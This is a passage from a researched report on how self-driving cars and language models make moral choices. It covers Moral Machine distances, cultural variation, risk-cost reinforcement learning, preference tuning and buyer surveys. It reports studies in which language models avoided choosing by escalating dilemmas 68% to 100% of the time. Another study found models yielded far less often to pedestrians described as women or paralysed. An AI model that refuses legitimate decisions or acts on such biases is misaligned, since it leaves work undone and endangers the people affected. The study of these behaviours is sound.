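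Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of them answered 10,000 generated dilemmas that varied the Moral Machine's nine factors. Configurations that reason at length before answering were slower, so they answered only 5,000. Takemoto estimated nine effects for each model, as Awad and colleagues had done for people, and measured the distance between the two sets:

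D = √ Σ (m_k − h_k)²

Here m_k is the model's effect for factor k, and h_k is the effect for people. Two very different models can be equally far from people. For example, two models that each match people on all factors but one could both have a distance of 0.49. The first has an effect of 1 for saving more lives, compared with 0.51 for people. The second has an effect of −0.14 for crossing legally, compared with 0.35 for people, so it favours jaywalkers.

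Distance fell by about 21% with each tenfold increase in size. The table gives typical distances calculated from Takemoto's fitted equation and the distance for a coin toss.

| Rater | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 1.39 |
| Model with 10 billion | 1.11 |
| Coin toss | 1.07 |
| Model with 100 billion | 0.89 |
| Model with 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

Surprisingly, a coin flip does about as well as a typical 10-billion-parameter model, partly because of the measure used. In people's choices, the number of lives has an effect of 0.51. A model that always saves the larger group has an effect of 1, which is 0.49 too high, while the coin's effect of 0 is 0.51 too low. These errors are almost the same size, even though the model matches about 76% of people's choices between larger and smaller groups and the coin matches only half.

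Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Reasoning at length also helped, mainly in small models. Takemoto estimates that it reduced the distance by about 30% in models with 1 billion parameters and 9% in those with 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference after adjusting for size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so a slow improvement would have been hard to detect.

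Predicting individual answers is a more direct test. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models predicted choices in Moral Machine dilemmas with 40% to 71% accuracy, and Qwen3.5-397B reached about 70%. Always predicting the more popular side would be right about 69% of the time if the dilemmas were spread evenly over the six main factors. The better models may therefore be about as accurate as a short list of majority preferences.

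Exaggerated preferences are still a problem for a reward model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models as close to the human average but often almost deterministic. If 76 raters in 100 save the larger group, the Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of 1.15. If a language model does so 99 times in 100, the gap is 4.6. Relative to a factor that the language model judged as people do, the reward model would then give the number of lives four times as much weight as it would with human raters.

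A distance of zero would also be a poor target. The human average includes an effect of 0.35 for social status, although visitors most often set the status slider to equal treatment. A model that ignored status and matched people on everything else would have a distance of 0.35, and many of those visitors would probably prefer it to a perfect match.

### Passengers against pedestrians

A language model can exaggerate a slight human preference into a fixed rule. In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) tested five models as the decision-maker in a vehicle whose brakes had failed. The vehicle could swerve into a concrete barrier and sacrifice its passengers, or stay on course and hit pedestrians. For each group, they varied the size, the share of young people, the share of women and the risk of death, with three levels of each. They also varied whether the pedestrians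 were crossing legally, which gave 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios.

Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini chose to save the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o almost every time. On the Moral Machine, people favoured pedestrians in only about 55 of 100 choices. Xu and colleagues describe the models' pattern as minimizing overall harm, but that can't be right for Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini, because some scenarios set six passengers with a 60% risk of death against two pedestrians with a 40% risk, or 3.6 expected deaths against 0.8. The team had also used a model to reword the instructions until the answers were stable, which may have removed some of the variation.

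Only GPT-4's choices varied enough for the researchers to estimate what influenced them. They fitted a binary logit model, the two-option version of the formula in the Dutch study. GPT-4 was more likely to save the passengers when their risk was higher, or when more of them were young or female. The next table applies the published coefficients to three cases. In the first two, half of each group is young and half is female.

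| Passengers | Pedestrians | Expected deaths | Chance that GPT-4 saves the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, 60% risk | Four, 40% risk | 2.4 against 1.6 | 2% or 23% |
| Six, 60% risk | Two, 40% risk | 3.6 against 0.8 | 15% or 71% |
| Six young women, 60% risk | Two older men, 40% risk | 3.6 against 0.8 | 65% or 96% |

The two figures in each row are for pedestrians crossing legally and illegally, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Its description of the data implies that GPT-4 was more likely to hit law-abiding pedestrians, while its discussion describes the models as blaming jaywalkers. A mislabelled variable is the most likely explanation. Either way, changing only the age and sex of the people involved greatly improves the passengers' chances of being spared, which conflicts with impartiality.

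The researchers also fitted decision trees, which repeatedly split the scenarios by the yes-or-no question that best separates the model's answers. On one branch for GPT-4, the model saved the passengers if more than two of them would be expected to die, at most one pedestrian would, and more than a quarter of the passengers were young. The branch also depended on how the pedestrians were crossing. An engineer can read such a tree more easily than a reward model's weights. But the tree summarizes the answers without showing how the model reached them, so it may be a poor guide to scenarios outside the 13,122.

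### What a worldwide average hides

A model can match the average of several populations without matching any of them. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Moral Machine scores for four countries on a scale where the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1, so people in a country that scores 0 may still have a preference. The last column gives the distance calculated from these three scores with Takemoto's formula.

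| Country | More lives | Young | High status | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| **Average of the four** | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0 |

A model that matched the average exactly would still be a distance of at least 0.34 from every country. A model that matched the United States would be 0.39 from the average but 0.78 from Japan. A developer who saw only the distance from the average would not know that the model suited one market much better than another.

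The language of the question matters too. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models. They used a similar distance over six factors. Random choices would score roughly 0.5 against the worldwide average. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three closest models, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Most models did no worse in languages with few speakers, so the differences don't simply reflect how many people speak a language.

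Those models are old, but language still affects results in newer tests. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, compared English and Chinese in 13 models, varying the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's reasoning separately. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in moral judgments as the language of the dilemma. A manufacturer that translated its dilemmas for each market but let the model reason in English could therefore miss the larger effect.

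### Simulating different groups of people

The Texas State patent application by Rathore and Griffith suggests a way to represent more than the average person's preferences. One claim covers using a language model to simulate moral reasoning while "considering demographic distinctions in human preferences". A developer might, for instance, ask the model to answer as an older woman from Texas. Another claim adds prompts that direct the model to consider several ethical theories. The claims do not require anyone to compare the simulated answers with those of real people from the same demographic groups.

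Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, made that kind of comparison for 20 countries, using the dilemmas of Jin and colleagues. Describing a country's values in the prompt had almost no effect. For the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, the distance between the model's answers and the country's real answers fell from 0.454 to 0.452.

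The researchers then simulated a small panel for each country, with a young, a middle-aged and an older resident and one profile of the whole country. They based the panel on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and wrote the prompts in the local language. Their method combines the four answers and pulls each decision toward the average of earlier decisions for the same country. It reduced Phi-4's distance to 0.346, and reduced the distance by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models tested.

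But the panel may not have simulated the countries very well. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave it the profile of a random country, or of the most different one, the improvement of about 0.09 on a 7-billion-parameter model shrank by at most 0.003. The reduction on a 14-billion-parameter model was larger, at about 0.02. Much of the improvement probably came from averaging, which makes answers less extreme. Less extreme answers score better on the distance measure whether or not the simulated residents resemble real people.

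Individual simulated people are even less reliable. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving a model a persona, especially a political one, shifted its moral choices much more than the same trait shifts real people's. A model asked to answer as an older woman may therefore produce a caricature. Averaging the simulated residents' answers can also hide one group's strong objection. The researchers tried to give such objections extra weight, but removing that step slightly reduced the average distance on all seven models.

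### Consistency, bias and public authority

Supporters of model raters could argue that a model doesn't get tired or bored. With its randomness switched off, it will normally give the same answer to the same prompt. Consistency is harder to maintain when the prompt is reworded. Jin and colleagues wrote five versions of each dilemma for two Llama 3 models, and any two versions produced the same answer 81% of the time. Judging by how often participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study departed from their usual choice, they would give matching answers to a repeated question between 68% and 89% of the time. The two studies asked different questions, but the models' advantage in consistency looks small.

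Asking several models may also provide less information than asking several people. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all approved of diverting a trolley from five workers to one, and all labelled their reasoning utilitarian. People often give the same answer, but the models' answers are not five independent judgments because the models learned from much of the same text.

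Many models also avoid choosing when they can. In *Act or Escalate?*, models that could pass a Moral Machine dilemma to a human did so 68% to 100% of the time. Jin and colleagues got around refusals by starting the model's answer with words to the effect that the car should save one side. This forces a choice too, so it hides any sign of the hesitation that *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) links to having no acceptable option.

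Models can inherit prejudice as well. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 3,157 descriptions of pedestrians about to cross a road and changed only the details about the pedestrian. The small model Qwen-3 8B stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% of those described as women, and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 8B stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for nearly everyone else, while GPT-4o showed only small differences. Because the bias depends heavily on the model, a developer would have to test each model for it.

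Removing personal details from the descriptions would help, since the models generally stopped more often without them. However, the software that turned the images into text produced 258 unrequested mentions of gender, which the researchers had to delete by hand.

Even an accurate and unbiased model would have less authority than the people it imitates. It can't be injured or bereaved in a crash, and nobody chose it to represent them. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that "alignment is not legitimacy", much as critics of the Moral Machine distinguished preferences from values. The two students in the Stony Brook project had little public authority either, so a model might not be much worse than a very small panel. But it would be a poor substitute for the citizens' assemblies that some researchers want.

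Language models could still help developers choose which dilemmas to ask people about. A developer could run thousands of dilemmas through several models, find those where the answers change with the wording, the language or the simulated age group, and ask a representative panel about a few hundred of them. The panel members would need an option to treat the victims alike, and only their answers would train the reward model.

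## Training on everyday risk instead of dilemmas

Most of the systems described so far learn from crashes in which someone is certain to get hurt. Many people who build self-driving cars think the vehicles should learn instead from ordinary choices of speed and distance, which they consider far more important. Some researchers have trained vehicles on those choices.

### The case against dilemmas

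A human driver hardly ever faces a real trolley problem, because three conditions must hold at once. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), the driver must see the crash coming in time to consider other paths, the only other path must also lead to a fatal collision, and the driver must still be able to steer into it. The article calls this combination "vanishingly unlikely" and notes that such crashes never appear in the news.

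Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) that the project's cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother. He thought that such a choice would usually mean the software had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s². At 40 km/h, the car stops about 1.5 metres short of the child. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 27 km/h unless it swerves, perhaps into someone else. The car faces this dilemma only at the higher speed, which saves its passengers 18 seconds per kilometre. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, says in The Wall Street Journal's *How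 Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) that this trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions about autonomous vehicles.

Ordinary driving also divides risk between people. A car that keeps further from the parked vehicles on its right gives more room to anyone stepping out between them and less room to oncoming drivers. Doing this once barely changes anyone's risk, but a fleet does it millions of times. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that self-driving cars could reduce total crashes while shifting risk from their passengers to pedestrians and cyclists. Sensors can also produce unequal risks unintentionally, since children are smaller than adults and harder to detect.

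Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes in his own name, also objects that dilemmas require knowledge no vehicle has. Current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and they cannot always tell how many people are ahead. They also cannot reliably predict whether a swerve will work, because other road users may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over. He concludes that vehicles should brake by default until engineers can manage these uncertainties.

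### Why a fleet still needs an answer

A fleet encounters rare events more often than a single driver does. Waymo's cars have driven 440 million kilometres by the company's own count, reported in *Waymo déclare que ses véhicules autonomes étaient impliqués dans des accidents*. Suppose a true dilemma came up once every 100 million kilometres. A person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would take more than 6,000 years to encounter one, but Waymo's fleet would already have encountered about four.

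Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* argues that the software will do something whenever a car faces a dilemma, even if manufacturers say they program cars to be safe and not to solve trolley problems. One of the manufacturers' approaches, responsibility-sensitive safety, is a set of rules for keeping a distance around the vehicle. The rules don't explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but a car that follows them will still respond in some way when it faces one.

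Mobileye's five rules have the same gap. Under four of them, the car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and must be careful where visibility is poor. The fifth requires it to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, which gives no guidance when every way of avoiding the first crash causes a second. In the company's simulations, no accidents occurred when every driver followed the rules, but Hölzer points out that a dilemma would most likely begin with someone breaking them.

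Braking by default is also an answer to the dilemma, because it leaves the harm with whoever is already in the lane, however many people that is. This may well be the best rule for a car that can barely predict the result of a swerve, but it would be harder to defend if sensors and predictions became much better.

The rarity of dilemmas is therefore a good reason to spend most of the effort on ordinary driving, but it doesn't justify leaving crash behaviour unexamined. A penalty that covers every probability of a collision, from one in a million to near certainty, could in principle handle both.

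### A penalty for risk to everyone

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained an agent called EthicAR with an ethical risk cost, a penalty based on how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt each person. They used no human feedback. The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm H:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_a))

Here Δv is the measure that Sidorenko and colleagues used for harm, the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. The constants are c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177, and c_a adjusts for impacts from the side or rear. The cost of a planned path combines three principles:

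J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users. J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is, raised to a power γ of at least 1. All three weights are 3.33.

The agent chooses a target speed, a position across the road and how far ahead to plan, up to two seconds. Another program does the steering. The agent earns a separate reward for speed and progress, plus 25 points for arriving. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

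In safe reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit η. Training does this by maximizing

reward − λ · (cost − η)

and raising λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much progress a unit of risk is worth, but does have to choose η. Li and Okhrin tried limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0.

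Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so an agent that replayed all moments equally would learn little from them. EthicAR stores its experiences and gives higher priority in replay to those it predicted badly. The priority combines the errors in predicted reward and predicted cost, weighting each by its share of their sum so that the larger error counts more. A near miss with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 4 gets a priority of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4. A quiet moment with errors of 1 and 0.2 gets about 0.87, so the agent may replay the near miss up to four times as often.

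### Moving away from a cyclist

A worked example shows how this cost divides risk. A self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) comes up behind a cyclist riding at 6 m/s, while another car approaches at 20 m/s in the opposite lane. Each car weighs 1,500 kg, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. Without the adjustment for angle, the formula gives a harm of 0.107 to the cyclist if the self-driving car hits them, and 0.286 to the people in each car if the cars collide head-on.

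Suppose squeezing past within the lane carries a 4% chance of hitting the cyclist. Moving out reduces this to 1% but adds a 0.5% chance of a head-on crash.

| In thousandths | Squeeze past | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Risk to people in the self-driving car | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Risk to people in the oncoming car | 0 | 1.4 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Average difference in risk (J_E) | 2.9 | 0.3 |
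| Worst possible harm (J_M, with γ = 1) | 107 | 286 |

Moving out lowers the average risk and spreads it more evenly by shifting risk from the cyclist to the people in both cars, including those in the oncoming car, who gain nothing from the overtaking.

With equal weights, however, the total cost of moving out is about 2.6 times that of squeezing past. The third term leaves out the small probability of a crash, so it is much larger than the other two, and equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. A higher γ shrinks the third term, and at γ = 5 moving out has the lower total cost. Li and Okhrin's list of settings gives no value for γ, although in this case it affects the result more than the weights do.

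The formula also assigns a cyclist and a driver the same harm at the same Δv, because the listed constants are the same for everyone. A cyclist has no seat belt or car body, so the cyclist's true harm is probably much higher than 0.107. Li and Okhrin chose to treat all road users equally, and suggest adding extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists if designers want to protect them more.

The table omits the best option, which is for the car to slow down and stay behind the cyclist until the opposite lane is clear. This would lower all three risks but delay the car. EthicAR did this in one of the recorded scenes, with a cyclist on a two-way road and congested oncoming traffic. An agent trained only on the reward tried to overtake, leaving the cyclist very little room.

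### What EthicAR learned from recorded traffic

Li and Okhrin trained the agent in a simulator on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. They compared it with a standard agent with no risk cost, an agent whose reward included the cost as a simple penalty, and versions of EthicAR without the prioritized replay or without memory of earlier moments. They also trained a "selfish" EthicAR that counted only the risk to the vehicle itself.

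| Agent | Average risk to others | Average risk to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost as a simple penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| EthicAR without prioritized replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Selfish EthicAR | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.029 |

*Results with a cost limit of 0.6, where the agent has one. Unless marked selfish, the agents with a cost counted everyone's risk.*

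EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard agent. The selfish version, which didn't count anyone else's risk, achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from careful driving, which protects everyone nearby. Counting the risk to others added a smaller improvement. Results varied widely, with a spread of 0.074 around EthicAR's average of 0.071.

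Li and Okhrin also emphasize that the ethical version was safer for the vehicle than the selfish one. This held at two of the three cost limits, but at the loosest limit the selfish version did slightly better (0.025 against 0.031). A car that backs off in ordinary traffic protects both its passengers and other road users. The finding probably doesn't carry over to dilemmas, where protecting the passengers may mean endangering someone else.

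In two of the four scenes that the researchers examined closely, the standard agent had the right of way and drove into a turning car. EthicAR gave way both times. A reward for lawful driving alone would not have penalized these crashes, because the standard agent had the right of way.

The tests assumed that the vehicle always knows exactly where everyone is. The researchers also used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists later took, with some random error added, to calculate the cost. A real car can't know those paths in advance, and the researchers name predicting them as the next step.

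### Who chose the weights?

EthicAR's harm formula comes from an earlier planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023). As Li and Okhrin summarize it, that planner scores candidate paths on five principles: minimizing total risk, protecting the worst-off person, treating people equally, accounting for who is responsible for the danger, and limiting the risk to any one person. Regional guidelines determine how much each principle counts.

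EthicAR's cost function keeps the first three principles but leaves out responsibility and the limit on individual risk. Adding either could change the result in the cyclist example. A risk limit of four thousandths per person would rule out squeezing past, whatever the average risk. If the oncoming driver were speeding, a responsibility principle could justify shifting more of the risk to that driver.

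The planner applies its weights each time it compares paths, so a regulator could read them and ask for different ones. EthicAR's weights affect its behaviour only through training, so changing them means training a new agent and testing whether it learned the intended behaviour. Li and Okhrin grant that such planners offer safety guarantees that engineers can verify, but object that they need careful tuning and rely on policies fixed in advance.

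Two researchers chose EthicAR's three weights and offer no moral argument for making them equal. They also set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at only 1.5 times the penalty for hitting a vehicle. Regional guidelines have a better claim to public authority, but someone still has to translate them into numbers.

Human raters could compare the two columns of the cyclist table, and a Bradley-Terry model could turn their answers into weights, much as Gros and colleagues estimated theirs. Few people have a feel for risks of a few thousandths, so it might help to describe the results of a million such overtakings. If H is read as the chance of a serious injury, squeezing past would seriously injure about 4,300 cyclists and 500 people in cars, while moving out would seriously injure about 1,100 cyclists and 3,000 people in cars. Raters would still be making a choice about who gets hurt, but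 they wouldn't have to pick a particular victim.

### Human preferences about ordinary driving

Researchers already use preferences to tune ordinary driving, though mostly to make it safer, smoother or closer to a particular style. Three recent systems use preferences from quite different sources.

| System | Source of the preferences | Data for tuning | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajHF | Human drivers and annotators | 3,835 clips | At least as close to the desired style as the untuned model in 75% of comparisons |
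| DriveDPO | Simulator rules and human-driven paths | About 103,000 samples | Driving score rose from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100 |
| VL-DPO | A vision-language model, plus human-rated paths | 2,037 scenes | Rater score rose from 7.29 to 8.16 out of 10 |

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed TrajHF with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and described it in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To find situations that reveal a driving style, they used moments when human drivers took over from the software. They collected 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving. The model generates eight paths for each situation, and a path earns more reward the closer it is to the one the human drove. Despite the title, the system has no reward model trained on comparisons.

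Five professional annotators then compared paths from the tuned and untuned models in 199 clips, without knowing which was which. The 75% includes ties, and the researchers had picked clips where the untuned model was far from the desired style, so the figure probably overstates the typical improvement. The team also reports a score of 94.0 on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, but it comes from a model trained without Li Auto's data, so it doesn't show whether the aggressive tuning made driving less safe.

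In one TrajHF example, the untuned model stayed behind vulnerable road users, while the tuned one moved into the opposite lane to pass them. Li and Okhrin counted a similar manoeuvre as a failure. Both teams can be right by their own standards, because TrajHF learned from drivers, without input from the people being overtaken.

The other two systems use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during the preference tuning. The policy's own probabilities take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

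P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a path, π₀ is the probability before tuning, and β controls how far the policy may move. If β is 0.1 and tuning has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula gives σ(0.139), or 53.5%. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences more probable.

A path learned by imitation can look very human and still end in a crash, a weakness that Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct in *DriveDPO*. Their policy chooses among 8,192 standard paths. Scores, rather than human comparisons, determine which path is preferred and which is rejected in each scene. The preferred path scores best on a mix of safety and similarity to what a human did, while the rejected path is close to the human's but has a poor safety score.

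This tuning improved the policy's score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 97.9 to 98.5 and for staying on the road from 97.3 to 98.1. The overall driving score multiplies these two scores by a weighted average of progress, keeping a safe time to collision, and comfort. Progress and time to collision each count 2.5 times as much as comfort. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula like this can't capture every risk. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the risk, so two policies with the same score could endanger different people.

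*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human judge with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the six researchers work at Waymo. Gemini receives camera images and 12 possible paths drawn on a map, describes the hazards step by step, and picks a path. The chosen path is paired with each of the 11 rejected ones. Unlike the language models that judged dilemmas, Gemini chooses among ways to drive through an ordinary scene.

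The team measured success with scores that human raters had given to paths in 479 other scenes. The original model scored 7.29, and training it to imitate the raters' favourite paths raised this to 7.84. Adding Gemini's comparisons brought it to 8.16, while adding comparisons made by people brought it to only 8.01. Gemini supplied 11 comparisons per scene and people supplied three, so the difference doesn't show that Gemini has better judgment. Without the human favourites, Gemini's comparisons raised the score only to 7.44, so most of the gain still depended on human judgment.

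In one of the paper's examples, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The original model is cautious, while the tuned model drives on more efficiently. The researchers count this as an improvement, and it may well be, but the raters' scores don't separate time saved for the passengers from risk added for the pedestrian.

### What companies say about crashes

The VL-DPO and TrajHF papers show that staff at Waymo and Li Auto work with human preferences, but neither paper addresses whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The companies may have studied that question without publishing their work.

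According to Jalopnik's *We Still Haven't Figured Out How Self-Driving Cars Should Make Life-Or-Death Decisions*, Waymo's David Margines said that when a car encounters a large animal such as a moose, the priority is to reduce the potential for injury to humans. This agrees with the strongest preference on the Moral Machine, for humans over pets, and few people would object to it. Waymo has also said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. Wilson (2025) replies in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* that the aim should be a world in which no car kills anyone. That exchange was about deaths in general, not choices between people.

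David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026). He argues that a self-driving car should in theory never be in a situation where it can't prevent an accident. This is a much stronger claim than saying that dilemmas are rare, and Goodall's example of a car boxed in at a traffic signal refutes it.

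## Whether people would buy, ride in and share the road with such vehicles

People can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they dislike, which *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* calls the "ethical opt-out". A crash rule that would save lives does little good if it leads buyers to keep driving themselves. Pedestrians cannot opt out, because they share the road with whatever vehicles other people have bought.

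### Six surveys from 2015

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 Americans about vehicles that would kill their own passenger to save more people. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians? | 76% chose sacrificing the passenger |
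| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? | 19 for the car that minimizes deaths, 50 for the one that protects passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among several crash rules | Sacrificing the passenger for ten got 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
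| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | 21 with the law, 59 without |

*Results for surveys 3, 4 and 6 are medians. Surveys 3, 5 and 6 used scales that ran up to 100.*

Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because people want everyone else to drive cars that minimize deaths but want to ride in cars that protect their own passengers. A government could remove that choice by requiring all cars to follow one rule, but even in the most favourable version of the sixth survey, average support for regulation was only about 42 out of 100. The researchers warned that such a law might delay safer vehicles for so long that it caused more deaths than it prevented.

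The sixth survey compared a law that required sacrifice with no law at all, so it can't show whether participants disliked the sacrifice, the government's involvement, or both. A third group, asked about a law that required cars to protect their passengers, would have helped to separate these objections. The median of 50 for the self-protective car in the third survey suggests that many people weren't keen on either vehicle.

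### The gap in other countries

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Participants chose among cars that always save the most people, always save pedestrians, always save occupants or choose at random. In Britain, 55% wanted all cars to save the most people, and 46% would pick that car for themselves. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 57% would buy that car. The gap between approving of a rule and buying a car that follows it was therefore much smaller than in the American surveys, and in Japan there was almost no gap for the most popular rule.

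Preferences shifted when Takaguchi and colleagues mentioned family. When British participants imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, the share who wanted the car that saves occupants rose from 23% to 57%. When the relative was often a pedestrian, the share who wanted the car that saves pedestrians rose from 23% to 50%. Japanese participants' answers shifted in the same directions. Buyers may therefore choose according to which relative they have in mind, which a salesperson could presumably influence.

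The researchers also offered participants pairs of cars priced from £15,000 to £23,000 to estimate how much each rule was worth to them. For the average British participant, replacing "save the most" with "save pedestrians" was as unwelcome as a £10,700 price rise. In Japan, the same change was as welcome as a £4,180 discount. The purchases were hypothetical, the participants were online volunteers, and individual answers varied widely, but a single rule for both countries would clearly please buyers in one much more than in the other.

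A Chinese survey of 580 people, summarized by Takaguchi and colleagues, found no moral preference between saving the most people and saving the car's occupants, but participants would pay more for a car that saved its occupants. Americans are therefore not the only people who prefer to buy a car that protects them.

German participants were more willing to sacrifice themselves. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, described their willingness as surprisingly high. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned 325 people, many of them students, to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Willingness to sacrifice the passenger was lowest among those answering as passengers and highest among those answering as pedestrians.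 When many lives were at stake, however, a majority in every role preferred to sacrifice the passenger. A later experiment used indirect questions to check whether people were answering to look good, and found no sign that they were.

Neither German study asked whether people would buy such a car, so the two don't contradict the American result. They matter for human feedback because a carmaker that recruited its customers as raters, and asked them to imagine themselves in the car, would get a reward model that favored passengers more than if it had recruited people at a bus stop.

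### Asking buyers to imagine being pedestrians

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, blamed the American result on the questions, because some scenarios put participants inside the car without reminding them that car buyers also walk. Three members of the team, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, later tested this in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They told some people that they were the passenger and others that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In the first experiment, 300 people rated how moral each of the two cars was and divided £50,000 between them.

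When participants considered both roles, the conflict disappeared. They judged the car that saves the ten to be more moral and were also more willing to buy it and ride in it.

This is a useful finding about surveys, but it doesn't remove the social dilemma. In the experiment, one car's rule determines what happens to the participant in either role. A real buyer chooses the rule only for their own car, which will almost never run them over. When they are on foot, the danger comes from other people's cars, which their purchase doesn't change. Asking participants to consider both roles is closer to asking them to vote on a rule for every car, and the result suggests that such a rule might win more support if voters first thought about being pedestrians.

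### The ethical knob

One response is to let each owner decide. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a dial with three settings. The altruistic setting always sacrifices the passengers to save others, the egoistic setting always saves the passengers, and the impartial setting minimizes deaths. An owner could turn the dial toward egoism when a child is on board. If only people outside the car are at risk, the dial has no effect and the car minimizes deaths.

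In a continuous version that handles uncertainty, the owner chooses a weight x for the passenger's life, which leaves 1 − x for anyone else's. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and picks the option with the lower score. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian is 70%, staying scores 0.28 and the car stays, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

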